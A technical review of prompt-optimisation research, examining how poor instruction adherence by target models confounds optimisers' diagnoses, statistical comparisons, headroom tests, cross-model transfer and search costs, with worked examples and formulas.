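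**The model may be unable to carry out the instruction.** A poker player can follow Wang's rule only with a decent estimate of equity, and Haiku's estimate was off by more than 0.15 in nearly a third of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner rarely misapplied the rule, but 51.5% of its classified errors came from poor estimates. Firmer wording will not give a model an ability it lacks. Shin tested ability more directly by removing the batch tool. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini then read all the files individually, which shows they had been able to do so before. Llama 3.3 70B reached only 24%, so it is unclear whether it could do the task.

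**The model misapplies the rule.** It knows the rule and can follow it, but misjudges what it requires in a particular case, as when Haiku called with an equity of 0.42. Vague rules are easier to misapply. A model could take "gently challenging" to mean curious, or think that praising every other message is not "automatic". The career trial provides no evidence on this, because the transcripts do not show how GPT-4o interpreted its instructions.

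**A trained habit outweighs the rule.** GPT-4o's praise is the most likely example, because the model praised participants at much the same rate whatever they said. Nepal and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that models learn to be agreeable partly because the people who rate their answers in training prefer agreement. The career trial did not test whether such training caused GPT-4o's praise. Haiku's caution in poker may also be a habit, in which case many of the errors that Wang calls misapplications belong in this category. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved the misapplications, but 96.4% of those that remained still erred towards caution.

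## Why optimisers misread failures to follow instructions

A wrong answer does not show whether the prompt contains a bad rule or the target model failed to follow a good one. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, one object-counting prompt included an instruction to pay particular attention to "a" and "an" because they imply one item. GPT-4, the optimiser, read some failed answers and reported that the prompt "does not clearly specify" that these words mean one. Acting on this diagnosis would produce a prompt that states the same rule twice. That might help a target that had overlooked the rule, but not one that had followed it and then added incorrectly.

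The template invited this mistake by asking why the prompt led to the errors, which assumes that the prompt was at fault. Ma and colleagues print four cases in which GPT-4 raised a problem that the prompt already addressed. In two, GPT-4 described the prompt as unclear. In the other two, it suggested that the target model was misreading the question, for instance by counting "three trumpets" as one item. That diagnosis is better if the target model had failed to follow the rule, but GPT-4 could still respond only by editing the prompt.

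An optimiser also cannot determine from the score alone whether a rule is bad or the target is failing to follow it. Suppose, as an invented example, that two prompts each run on 50 questions. One contains a useless rule that the target always follows, and the other contains a sound rule that the target follows on only 20. Both prompts could score poorly.

| | Followed, right | Followed, wrong | Ignored, right | Ignored, wrong | Score |
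|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless rule | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Sound rule | 18 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 60% |

The optimiser should replace the useless rule but keep the sound one, which gives 90% correct answers when followed, and find a way to make the target follow it more often. But reading only failed answers makes the sound rule look worse than it is. If the optimiser draws four of the 20 errors at random, there is a 63% chance that all four come from answers that ignored the rule. It does not read the 18 correct answers that followed the rule, which are the best evidence in the rule's favour. If the optimiser assumes that the target followed the rule, it will conclude that the rule does not work, and may delete the rule or add more.

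### Reflection on real and made-up errors

To find out how much reflection contributes, Ma and colleagues compared five methods that differed only in how they wrote new prompts. All five created initial prompts in the same way, used the same search procedure and wrote the same number of new prompts per round. The baseline, Iterative-APE, only repeated APE's resampling step, in which GPT-4 reworded the best prompts without seeing any errors. It matched the reflection methods on many of the tasks and generally beat the score-based method OPRO. Two more elaborate versions of APO were not notably better than APO itself.

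These results do not prove that the methods are equally good. Ma and colleagues plotted the best of three runs for each method, and within each run they tracked the highest test accuracy any prompt had reached so far. The highest of many scores depends on luck as well as prompt quality, and it can hide modest differences between methods.

They then tested whether reflection needs real errors. They altered the target's answers to the training questions and asked GPT-4 to reflect on a sample of these made-up errors, leaving the rest of the procedure unchanged. With Llama-2-70B-chat as the target, the resulting prompts did about as well on three of four tasks as prompts based on real errors. On the fourth, object counting, they did slightly worse, although the best scores were still close.

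GPT-4 still received real questions with their correct answers, and the search kept the prompts that scored best on them. But GPT-4 could evidently propose useful prompts without information about the target model's errors, presumably by drawing on what it had already learned about tasks like counting.

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 sort the feedback on object counting into groups of similar complaints. The groups largely overlapped, whether the errors were made up or came from Llama-2 or GPT-3.5. The complaint about "a" and "an" accounted for 12% of the feedback on made-up errors, 20% on Llama-2's real errors and 22.7% on GPT-3.5's. Real errors therefore had some influence, but GPT-4 often raised this complaint even when the errors were made up.

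GPT-4 also repeated itself. From the second step on, more than half of the new feedback on a prompt fell into the same group as earlier feedback on that prompt or its predecessors. Some repetition would occur by chance. If GPT-4 picked complaints at random from ten equally common ones, a new complaint would match at least one of $m$ earlier ones with probability

$$1-(1-0.1)^m$$

This is 47% for six earlier complaints and 61% for nine. The measured rate is therefore roughly what we would expect if the complaints were drawn from a short stock list. If each revision had solved the problem it addressed, the rate should have been much lower.

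However, the groups are broad, so the rate may overstate the repetition. In the group about "a" and "an", one complaint suggests that the target overlooks these items, and another that it counts each of them as two. GPT-4 could have raised these complaints in response to different errors, and they would still have counted as a repetition.

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the repetition. GPT-4 may have guessed at causes from its knowledge of the task, or it may have found real causes but written unsuitable revisions. Their insertion experiment, in which the target models often ignored new instructions, suggests a third possibility, that GPT-4 diagnosed the error correctly and wrote a good rule, but the target did not follow it. Ma and colleagues did not record whether the target followed the rules that GPT-4 wrote in response to earlier feedback, so the experiment cannot distinguish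 between these explanations.

### Useful content in unsuitable wording

Another experiment separated the content of revised prompts from their wording. Ma and colleagues took the prompts that APO had selected after its first and second steps and had GPT-4 reword them using Iterative-APE, without further reflection. If reflection had added nothing useful, rewording these prompts should have worked no better than rewording the initial ones.

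It did work better on most tasks, so APO had added useful content within a step or two. The best reworded prompt also beat the best prompt from APO's full search on most tasks, which suggests that APO's phrasing often did not suit the target. Rewording the second-step prompts was not consistently better than rewording the first-step ones, so more reflection did not always improve the content.

The comparison somewhat favours rewording, because it uses the better of two searches. GPT-4 may also have added or dropped details while trying to preserve the meaning. Without a measure of adherence, we can't tell whether the target followed the reworded prompts more closely or the new wording helped for some other reason, as "take a deep breath" seems to have done. Still, an optimiser that changes a rule's content after every failure risks discarding good content that only needed better wording.

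### Wrong labels with a newer model

In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a related test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is much stronger than GPT-3.5 but no longer current. They gave the optimiser the target's real answers but replaced the correct answers, or labels, with false ones. On arithmetic problems, for example, they added a random whole number between −10 and 10 to the correct answer. The other tasks were expert-level science questions and Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is telling the truth.

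Wrong labels did not significantly reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on statistical power, the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Melcer and colleagues calculated power for a large effect, a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. When every new prompt replaced the old one, they had 30 runs per condition and a power of 0.79, so each comparison would have missed such an effect about one time in five. When a new prompt replaced the old one only if it scored better on validation questions, they had five runs per condition and a power of 0.12. Those comparisons would have missed even a large effect almost nine times out of ten, so they provide very little evidence. The runs without validation are fair evidence against a large loss, but a small one could easily have gone unnoticed.

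Real labels may matter more for choosing between prompts than for writing them. In an exploratory test on arithmetic, using wrong labels for validation as well as for reflection lowered accuracy for one of two prompt-writing methods. This fits the made-up-error experiment, where the search used real scores to select prompts.

Removing the labels significantly hurt performance on Web of Lies when there was no validation step. Melcer and colleagues think that optimisation mostly improves answer format and general habits, such as reasoning step by step, keeping answers within the length limit, and not concluding "unknown" too soon. In their view, it rarely uses insights from a particular question. A wrong label could still teach some of these habits, for instance by showing that a puzzle is supposed to have a definite answer.

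Melcer and colleagues found that rewording alone brought no significant improvement, which seems to conflict with the success of Iterative-APE. The starting prompts may explain much of the difference. Ma and colleagues began with prompts that GPT-4 had written from task examples, so there was content to reword, whereas Melcer and colleagues began with single sentences such as "Answer the given multiple choice question."

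### A false rule that outscored a true one

One of the best prompts for the Web of Lies puzzles contained a false rule that the puzzles always have definite answers. The correct answer about a person is occasionally "unknown", but Claude gave that answer too often. Melcer and colleagues traced the rule to a run in which a language model judged the answers for the optimiser. This judge wrongly stated that a puzzle had a definite solution for everyone in it, and the optimiser then wrote the rule. When Melcer and colleagues tested the prompt's eight sections separately, the section containing this rule had a clearer effect on accuracy than the others.

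When the optimiser was given the true answers, it usually wrote a softer and more accurate rule, such as to try several approaches before concluding "unknown". But Claude often followed this rule only partly, stopping early and answering "unknown". Melcer and colleagues give no adherence rate for either rule, but a hypothetical calculation shows how the false one could score higher. If one puzzle in ten has the answer "unknown", a target that never gives this answer can still get 90% right, while one that gives up on a third of the solvable puzzles can get at most 70%. An optimiser given only these scores will keep the false rule, with no evidence that the more accurate one might have worked with firmer wording.

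### Evidence that real failures matter

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) concludes that reflection on concrete failures is essential. In its tests on hard arithmetic problems with GPT-4o-mini, two methods without such reflection, OPRO and Self-Refine, returned the starting prompt unchanged in all five runs. Self-Refine does criticise the prompt, but only in general terms and without seeing failed answers.

But the starting prompt scored 62.4% on the test questions. GEPA's prompts averaged 34.0%, and those of MAGE, Singh's extension of GEPA, averaged 46.4%. Both methods reflect on failures. Reflection was therefore needed to change the prompt, but the changes made it much worse.

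Singh attributes GEPA's result to overfitting on only 30 training questions. The figures fit this explanation poorly. An overfitted prompt should do well on the training questions, but in one run GEPA had reached only 36.7% on them after its first iteration. The starting prompt scored about 33% on the same questions, so the training and test questions may have differed in difficulty or scoring. On a set of logic problems, the starting prompt and GEPA both averaged 79.2%, so reflection brought no gain there either.

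Full transcripts give optimisers better evidence than wrong final answers alone, because they also record the target's messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, a coding agent analysed all the transcripts from a set of training tasks and wrote a new prompt in a single pass. The agent wrote programs to count what the target, GPT-5.4-mini, had done, and found, for example, that 123 of 284 calls to one lookup tool were exact duplicates. It also noticed that the target had never made a payment in any of 50 telecom support sessions, although some problems required one. An optimiser that read only a few failures at a time would probably miss that omission.

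Across four benchmarks, the agent's prompts raised accuracy by an average of 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA's. However, GEPA was limited to 120 evaluations, far fewer than the 1,839 or more in its original tests. When GEPA also received separate validation data, it did better than the agent on two of the four benchmarks and worse on the other two.

In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent control the whole search, including which questions to test and when to return to an earlier prompt. With the same number of calls to the target model, the agent scored 53.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and GEPA scored 42.2%. The agent led by only 1.3 to 1.8 points on two mathematics tests and HotpotQA.

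An optimiser can also use the target model's failures to generate new training examples. *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) describes one that does this, and reports that its gains disappear if it generates the examples at random.

### When the optimiser already knows the task

These results can be compatible with the experiments on made-up errors and wrong labels if reflection matters mainly on tasks that the optimiser does not know well. Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, tested this with an agent, ReAPO, which normally compares up to 15 of the worst transcripts with the expected behaviour. In one condition, they gave it only the overall score after each round. The target model was always GPT-4.1 Mini, and the table gives test scores in per cent.

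| Task | Optimiser | Starting prompt | Scores only | Full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 Mini | 39.3 | 39.3 | 68.5 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 39.3 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| Database queries | GPT-5 | 70.7 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| Insurance claims | GPT-5 | 66.6 | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Meeting scheduling | GPT-5 | 51.4 | 36.1 | 71.1 |

GPT-5 could write a good prompt for HotpotQA without seeing any errors, while GPT-4.1 Mini made no progress. On meeting scheduling, even GPT-5 needed the transcripts, and without them its prompt was worse than the starting one. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned about common tasks in training and includes that knowledge in the prompt. They did not check GPT-5's training data, but the results fit this explanation. It would also explain why GPT-4 did not need to see real errors on public tasks such as object counting.

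### Does any of these optimisers check adherence?

A transcript can show whether the target followed a rule, but none of the three transcript-reading agents has a fixed step for checking this. The agent in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* reads only runs of the old prompt and finishes before the target receives the new rules. ReAPO runs the target again after each revision, but its instructions are to sort failures by type of reasoning error and work out which strategy or knowledge would have prevented them. They don't include checking whether the prompt already contained that strategy, so ReAPO can easily mistake an ignored rule for a missing one.

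The PUPA test requires a model to get help from an external model without passing on the user's private information. ReAPO's prompt contained explicit privacy rules, yet GPT-4.1 Mini scored 88.9% for privacy with it, compared with 93.9% with GEPA's prompt. Qwen3.5-9B scored 96.1% with the same ReAPO prompt and 86.9% with GEPA's. Dumitrescu and colleagues conclude that Qwen followed ReAPO's rules more reliably, although they infer this from the leaks and did not measure adherence separately. An optimiser given only GPT-4.1 Mini's leaks might have rewritten rules that worked well for another model.

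ReAPO also made the opposite mistake, keeping a bad rule that the target followed. On the insurance task, it added an early rule telling the target, GPT-5, to return its answer as JSON text. The software accepted only answers submitted through a tool, so some runs ended without a scored answer. Later revisions kept the rule and tried to work around the problem, even though ReAPO could read the transcripts. When Dumitrescu and colleagues changed the software to force a final tool call, the same prompt's score rose from 80.2% to 94.4%.

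Li and colleagues' agent came closest to checking adherence. On HotpotQA, it found that the target had confused a company with its chief executive. It added a rule that a "who" question needs a person as the answer, then retested the question to see whether the target now named a person. On competition mathematics, it compared errors under the new and previous prompts and confirmed that a new rule had stopped the target from citing "known answers" instead of working them out.

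On Terminal-Bench, the agent found a bad rule that the target had followed. Validation accuracy had dropped by three points after a revision, and the agent traced the drop to a narrower search command that missed some files. It went back to the earlier prompt and added one sentence about formatting. The new prompt scored 71.2%, the best validation score of that run.

The agent made these checks on its own initiative, and Li and colleagues do not report how often it did so or how often the target followed each rule. A routine check would record whether the target followed each rule, both when it answered correctly and when it failed. In the invented example at the start of this section, this would show that the target got 90% of answers right when it followed the sound rule and 40% when it ignored it. That difference would strongly suggest keeping the rule and changing how the prompt presents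 it.

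## What poor adherence costs the search for a better prompt

When the target model follows a good instruction only some of the time, the instruction produces a smaller gain, and the optimiser needs many more rollouts to distinguish that gain from luck. Even an optimiser that diagnoses every failure correctly can therefore throw away a good instruction.

### A simple model of the cost

As an illustration, suppose an instruction raises accuracy by $d$ when the target model follows it and changes nothing otherwise. If adherence, the fraction of cases in which the target follows the instruction, is $a$, the measured gain is $a\,d$.

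Let $p_0$ be the accuracy under the old prompt and $p_1 = p_0 + a\,d$ the accuracy under the new one. If each prompt runs on its own sample of $n$ items, the measured difference has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

A standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is 2.8 standard errors wide. Setting $a\,d$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

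$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{(a\,d)^2}$$

The numerator hardly changes with adherence, so the number of items is roughly proportional to $1/a^2$, and halving adherence roughly quadruples it. The table gives this number for an old accuracy of 60% and an instruction worth 10 points. Its last column gives the chance that the new prompt scores higher than the old one when each is tested on 50 items, counting a tie as half.

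| Adherence | Visible gain (points) | Items needed per prompt | New prompt ahead on 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 350 | 85% |
| 80% | 8 | 560 | 80% |
| 50% | 5 | 1,470 | 70% |
| 30% | 3 | 4,100 | 62% |
| 10% | 1 | 37,500 | 54% |

At 30% adherence, comparing two prompts takes about 8,200 rollouts. Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA at most 7,051 rollouts for a whole search.

Many studies use far fewer items. Ma and colleagues used 50 training questions, Singh used 30, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 20 in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*. With 50 items per prompt, the test would detect the full 10-point gain only 18% of the time and the 3-point gain 6% of the time. The second figure is barely above the test's false-alarm rate. But Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, used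 559 puzzles for training and another 559 for testing.

Optimisers don't usually run significance tests, though. They keep whichever prompt scores higher, and the last column shows how often that prompt is the better of the two. This works fairly well when the target always follows the instruction, but at 30% adherence it is not much better than tossing a coin.

Testing many prompts makes this worse. If 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60% and each is tested on its own 50 items, the best of them will score about 73% on average, by luck alone. Among such scores, the search can easily miss a rule with a visible gain of three points.

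Checking adherence directly takes far fewer answers than measuring a rule's effect on accuracy. If the target follows a verifiable instruction 30% of the time, ten answers will almost certainly include one that breaks it. That is enough to show that the rule has not been properly tested, because the target does not follow it reliably.

### Paired tests and side effects

The model assumes that each prompt is tested on a separate sample of questions, but most optimisers can test competing prompts on the same questions. Comparing the answers question by question then removes the effect of differences in difficulty, which can be large. When Zhang and colleagues tried 100 combinations of prompts in a two-step HotpotQA system with Claude Haiku 4.5, differences between questions explained 91% of the variance in scores, while the main effects of the prompts explained less than 0.5%.

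For a paired test, the number of items depends on the churn $c$, here the share of items whose result changes in either direction:

$$n \approx 7.85\times\frac{c-(a\,d)^2}{(a\,d)^2}$$

In the best case, the instruction corrects some wrong answers and changes nothing else, so the churn equals the visible gain. The example then needs 70 to 80 items at full adherence, depending on the exact test, and about 260 at 30% adherence. As adherence $a$ falls, the number of items grows as $1/a$ instead of $1/a^2$.

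Real prompt edits change more results than that. In the tests by Mitra and Mahmud, an optimised prompt changed the result on 13 of 49 legal questions for a net gain of one. If 20% of the items in the example flip for unrelated reasons, half in each direction, the number of items needed rises to about 230 at full adherence and 2,000 at 30%. Pairing still reduces the number needed, but poor adherence now multiplies it by almost as much as with separate samples.

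An ignored instruction may also do harm, which the calculation so far leaves out. In the insertion experiment by Ma and colleagues, some scores fell with prompts whose added instruction the language model had never carried out. If the mere presence of the text lowers the score by $s$ points, the visible gain becomes $a\,d - s$. With separate samples and a loss of two points, the number of items required rises from 350 to 560 at full adherence, and from 4,100 to 37,500 at 30% adherence.

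If including the rule also lowers the score by three points, it brings no net gain at 30% adherence, although it would still add seven points if the target always followed it. More rollouts would only confirm that the new prompt is no better than the old one for this target and this wording. The optimiser would have to raise adherence first. The target may also follow a rule mainly on easy items, where the rule helps least, and this would reduce the measured gain further.

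### Why half the runs failed

Zhang and colleagues compared six optimisation methods, including APE, OPRO and a DSPy-style method that adds worked examples. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 72 runs, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the target. Each run tried about 100 candidate prompts. In 49% of the runs, the optimised prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one on 100 test questions.

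However, this figure combines two different situations. On HelpSteer2, where the task is to rate answers against a rubric, every method's average score beat that of the unoptimised prompt, and the best method raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. Every method that reached 74 points produced prompts with the same structure, an explicit rubric with the result in JSON. Haiku could produce this format but wrote prose by default, a pattern Zhang and colleagues call "can but doesn't".

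On the other three tasks, the average change was between −0.2 and −0.8 points. If none of the 18 HelpSteer2 runs fell below the unoptimised prompt, then 35 of the other 54 (65%) did. Most of these losses are small enough to be noise. But on WildBench, a set of varied user requests, the DSPy-style method lost 3.8 points with Haiku and 4.4 with Amazon's Nova Lite. The losses are similar on both models, which suggests that the optimised prompts really were worse.

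The winning instruction on HelpSteer2 probably had both a large effect and high adherence, which under the cost model would explain why 20 training questions were enough to find it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure adherence, but Haiku can produce the required format on request, so it probably followed the instruction.

Zhang and colleagues propose testing for room for improvement before any search. A developer generates 10 to 20 candidate prompts, runs them and the original on 20 questions set aside for the test, and optimises only if the best candidate beats the original by more than two points. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. They report that it separated their one success from all three of their failures.

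Four tasks are too few to establish a threshold. The best gains were 6.8 points on HelpSteer2 and at most 1.1 on the others, so any cut-off between those values would have separated them. Their other figures are less encouraging:

- APE, which also generates prompts and ranks them, gained only 1.3 points on HelpSteer2 with about 100 candidates. A quick sample of 10 to 20 could easily have missed the headroom.
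- With Nova Lite, the best method gained 2.1 points on HelpSteer2, just enough to pass, but the other five scored below the unoptimised prompt.

When a developer tests 20 candidate prompts on 20 questions, the best score is partly due to luck, which could produce a false pass. Poor adherence can produce a false fail, because candidates that the target model ignores will all score much like the original prompt. The developer could guard against a false fail by checking whether the target model followed the candidates' instructions.

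### Is there anything to gain?

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) argue that a better prompt can fix errors of format or protocol, but not missing knowledge or too little room for the output. They count all three as headroom, but if headroom means how much a better prompt could improve results, only the format and protocol errors provide any.

Their experiments on this distinction cover the first two. When they limited qwen3.8-flash to 150 output tokens, the prompts from every method got the minimum score. On 190 expert-level science questions, five prompts scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and GEPA rejected every revision in 28 iterations. On another set of expert questions, GEPA wrote specialist rules, including some about chemical notation, but the answers did not improve. The target model may have lacked other knowledge it needed, or it may not have applied the rules.

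Yang and Li also conclude that structured search for better prompts doesn't reliably improve the results of strong reasoning models, and that other optimisers mostly did no better. The evidence for this is weaker, because most of their comparisons used 5 examples for development, 8 for validation and 20 for the final test. They treat differences of up to one point as noise because repeating the same prompt on the same day changed its score by at most 0.7 points. These repeats show how stable the score is on those 20 examples, but not how well it represents performance on others.

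A search that finds no improvement is weak evidence that no better prompt exists. On a financial analysis task with GPT-6 as the target model, the optimiser ESPO kept the original prompt, while another optimiser, GEPA, raised the score from 0.70 to 0.84. Removing the rules in GEPA's prompt that copied the scoring rubric lowered the score by 0.035, so they accounted for about a quarter of the gain. The rest came from better instructions for the task.

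*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, by Shuzhi Gong and Hechuan Wen, tested whether room for improvement explains which prompt edits succeed. Across 2,095 consecutive prompt pairs from DSPy, it had almost no correlation with the gain from an edit (0.047). But they measured room for improvement as the share of wrong answers, including answers that no prompt would fix, so the real relationship could be stronger.

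Phrases such as "make sure to" were associated with mathematics scores 10.3 points lower, a difference that also has several possible causes. Most of it came from one set of easy arithmetic problems, and accuracy on mathematics already averaged 97%, so scores could fall much further than they could rise. Gong and Wen say their analysis could not fully control for some influences, including differences in how models follow instructions.

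Earlier work found less headroom in larger target models. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) optimised prompts for judging the sentiment of film reviews. Accuracy rose by 12% in relative terms for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, by 5.9% for one with 72 billion, and by 1.1% for the far larger DeepSeek V3. The searches used 500 training examples, which made them less exposed to noise than most, but DeepSeek's gain was still only three more correct answers out of 500.

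Poor adherence probably doesn't explain that trend, because larger models tend to follow instructions at least as well as smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the larger models already understood the task, and the optimised prompts were mostly light rewordings. The models are now old, and the study left out reasoning models. GPT-6's gain on financial analysis shows that a strong model can still benefit from an optimised prompt on a less familiar task.

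### When more training items do not help

More items reduce chance error, but they cannot create a difference between prompts that are equally good on average. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split the variation in scores among $N$ candidate prompts into two parts. If the target answers one question $M$ times with each prompt, and $p_n$ is the true success rate with prompt $n$, the expected variance of the measured scores is the sum of

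$$\text{noise}=\frac{N-1}{MN^2}\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{signal}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_n (p_n-\bar p)^2$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the success rates. The noise comes from luck in the target's answers and shrinks as $M$ grows. The signal comes from real differences between the prompts. If the prompts differ only in rules that the target follows a share $a$ of the time, as in the cost model, every difference shrinks by the factor $a$ and the signal by $a^2$.

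Gao and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer questions and trained a second copy of it to write the prompts. On IFBench, where the signal was larger than the noise, optimising prompts this way raised accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%, and GEPA did about as well. On AIME, where the noise was larger, optimising on all 30 problems from 2024 barely changed accuracy on the 2025 problems, which went from 47.0% to 47.2%. GEPA scored 46.9%.

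A prompt that helped with one AIME problem often hurt on another, so the differences between prompts cancelled out when the researchers averaged over all 30 problems. They then kept only two problems on which the candidate prompts differed strongly. The resulting prompt scored 54.0% on the 2025 problems and 62.2% on the 2026 problems, where the unoptimised model scored 54.4%.

A single training problem was too few. The training score improved, but test accuracy was 47.8% with one choice of problem and 45.0% with another. On IFBench, where the same advice helps with most questions, removing training questions was a mistake. Training on one question raised the training score by 38 points, but test accuracy was only 35.4%.

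Choosing informative items also requires many rollouts. To measure the signal on AIME, Gao and colleagues generated 128 answers for each pairing of 16 prompts with 30 problems, a total of 61,440 rollouts before any optimisation. This is affordable with a small model run locally but would be expensive with a large commercial one.

A weak signal may also mean either that none of the candidate prompts contained a useful idea or that the target model followed them too rarely for the scores to differ. The best AIME prompt told the model to write down its unedited thoughts, including doubts and dead ends, but the model's accuracy with that prompt does not show how fully it obeyed.

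### Telling the causes apart

These studies attribute disappointing results to a lack of headroom, to noise (chance variation in the answers between runs) or to overfitting (real improvement on the training items that does not carry over to others). Poor adherence can look much like a lack of headroom. The table shows what evidence would distinguish the causes.

| Cause | Training items | New items | Adherence to the new rules |
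|---|---|---|---|
| Poor adherence | little gain | little gain | low |
| No headroom | little gain | little gain | can be high |
| Noise | gain disappears when the prompt runs again | little gain | can be high or low |
| Overfitting | gain remains when the prompt runs again | little gain or a loss | usually high |

Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the first two rows. Knowing that adherence is low is not enough either, because a rule that the target ignores may also be useless. The optimiser would need to compare accuracy between answers that followed the rule and answers that did not, or raise adherence and check whether accuracy changes.

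A second run of the winning prompt on the training items is enough to separate the last two rows. Zhang and colleagues blame both noise and overfitting for their failed runs. Methods that revised prompts over several rounds scored up to 5.6 points higher on training questions than on test questions, while APE showed no such gap. APE also chose from about 100 candidates, so luck should have inflated its training score too. This suggests that the other methods overfitted, although APE's candidates may have been more alike, which would reduce the effect of luck.

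The causes can also occur together. If the target model follows a good rule 30% of the time, the rule produces a small gain, which noise then hides. The search can instead select a prompt that contains the answers to a few training questions, because it brings a large and immediate gain on those questions.

### Using the prompt on another model

When a developer switches models, the old optimised prompt often still helps, but usually less than one made for the new model. Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026), in *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, tested this with four small models and four programming tasks. Prompts made for the model being tested raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 1.3 points for prompts made for one of the other models. The reused prompts raised average accuracy on two of the tasks and slightly lowered it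 on the other two.

In the chess study by Lesort and colleagues, 31 of 49 transfers between models improved the result, 16 made it worse and 2 changed nothing. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), 11 models lost an average of 1.4 points when they used one another's prompts on a test of logical inference between texts. They gave the same prediction as with their original prompt on 90.4% of items, so most of the added text made no visible difference.

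The choice of optimiser can matter more than whether the prompt was optimised for the model that uses it. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested a method that optimises prompts for questions about images. Prompts that the method had optimised for three other models, used unchanged on Qwen3.5-4B, scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt TextGrad had optimised for Qwen3.5-4B itself. When the method optimised for Qwen3.5-4B directly, its lead over TextGrad was 4.7 points.

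A prompt optimised for one model can work badly on another. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes prompts for correcting grammar, scored by a measure that gives more weight to avoiding wrong corrections than to catching every error. A prompt optimised for Gemini raised Claude's score from 57.6 to 58.4, but Qwen3-8B scored only 23.6 with it. Qwen3-8B's own optimised prompt had raised its score from 50.7 to 52.3. Part of the gap may be due to batch size, because Qwen3-8B corrected five sentences at a time with its own prompt and fifteen with the Gemini prompt.

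Whether an optimised prompt helps a different model also depends on the kind of prompt. *APO-DD* (2026) describes prompts for working out which messages in a group chat belong to the same conversation, optimised for Qwen3.5-9B. On Gemma-4-12B, the version with optimised task instructions mostly did better than the starting prompt. Another version, which had consistently improved Qwen's results, mostly did worse than the starting prompt.

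A prompt can stop working on a new model because the model doesn't follow the prompt's rules, or because those rules correct mistakes that only the old model made. The scores don't show which is the cause. Adherence probably differed in at least one earlier case, the privacy test by Dumitrescu and colleagues, where the same rules were associated with fewer leaks from one model than from another.

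### Starting again after a new release

Zhang and colleagues argue that an optimised prompt has a shorter life than the model it was made for. As evidence, they cite differences in results between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nova Lite. All six methods improved performance on HelpSteer2 with Haiku, but only one did with Nova Lite. On another task, one method improved performance with Haiku and four did with Nova Lite. However, these models come from different companies and are not successive versions of one model.

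*Rethinking Prompt Optimization* (Davari, Garg and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the effect of an upgrade by moving prompts optimised for GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o (both models have since been replaced). On five tasks, the old optimised prompts beat one-sentence default prompts by 1.0 to 3.4 points. Much larger gains were possible on some tasks. In a test of recognising geometric shapes, the default prompt scored 54.8% on GPT-4o and the transferred prompt scored 58.2%, while a new search starting from the default prompt found one that scored 79.0%.

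Starting the new search from the transferred prompt gave 75.1%, so reusing the earlier work made the result worse. On questions about a table of penguins, further optimisation lowered the transferred prompt's score from 95.8% to 92.3%. Davari and colleagues attribute this to an optimiser that looks only at errors and overwrites instructions that were working. When they had the optimiser also identify what had helped in correct answers, and combined several rounds of feedback, the scores rose to 84.5% for shapes and 98.0% for penguins, with 4 to 6% fewer model calls.

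Estimates of what a new search costs vary widely. Zhang and colleagues put it at $1,000 to $5,000 with DSPy and $5,000 to $10,000 with TextGrad, for three tasks. Lesort and colleagues spent about $800 on their entire study of six optimisers and eight target models. Faisal and colleagues ran 80 GEPA searches for $53.83 in fees for the reflecting model, or 67 cents each, plus the cost of running the small target models. GEPA also added about 700 tokens to the prompt on average, which the developer pays for with every later request.

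Most of the work in a search consists of running the target model. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, write the cost of a GEPA search as

$$C \approx (K N_{\text{val}} + 2Ab)\,c_{\text{target}} + A\,c_{\text{reflect}}$$

Here $A$ is the number of attempted revisions, $b$ the size of the small batch used to screen each one, and $K$ the number that pass and are then tested on all $N_{\text{val}}$ validation items. The last factors are the prices of one call to the target model and one to the reflecting model. Over 96% of the tokens in their searches went to answering questions. Poor adherence weakens the effect of a revision, and detecting a weaker effect requires a larger $N_{\text{val}}$, which increases the largest part of the cost.

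Oved and colleagues reduced that part of the cost by searching with a cheap target model and then using the prompt on a more expensive one. In 36 of 48 cases, the result matched or beat a prompt that the expensive model had optimised for itself. The search cost between a fifth and a fourteenth as much for two groups of models, and even less for a third group. But the cheap searches used a strong model for reflection, while in the comparison searches each model reflected for itself. Further tests showed that the improvement in quality came from the reflecting model. The method also fails if the cheap model can hardly do the task, or if the expensive one has no room to improve.

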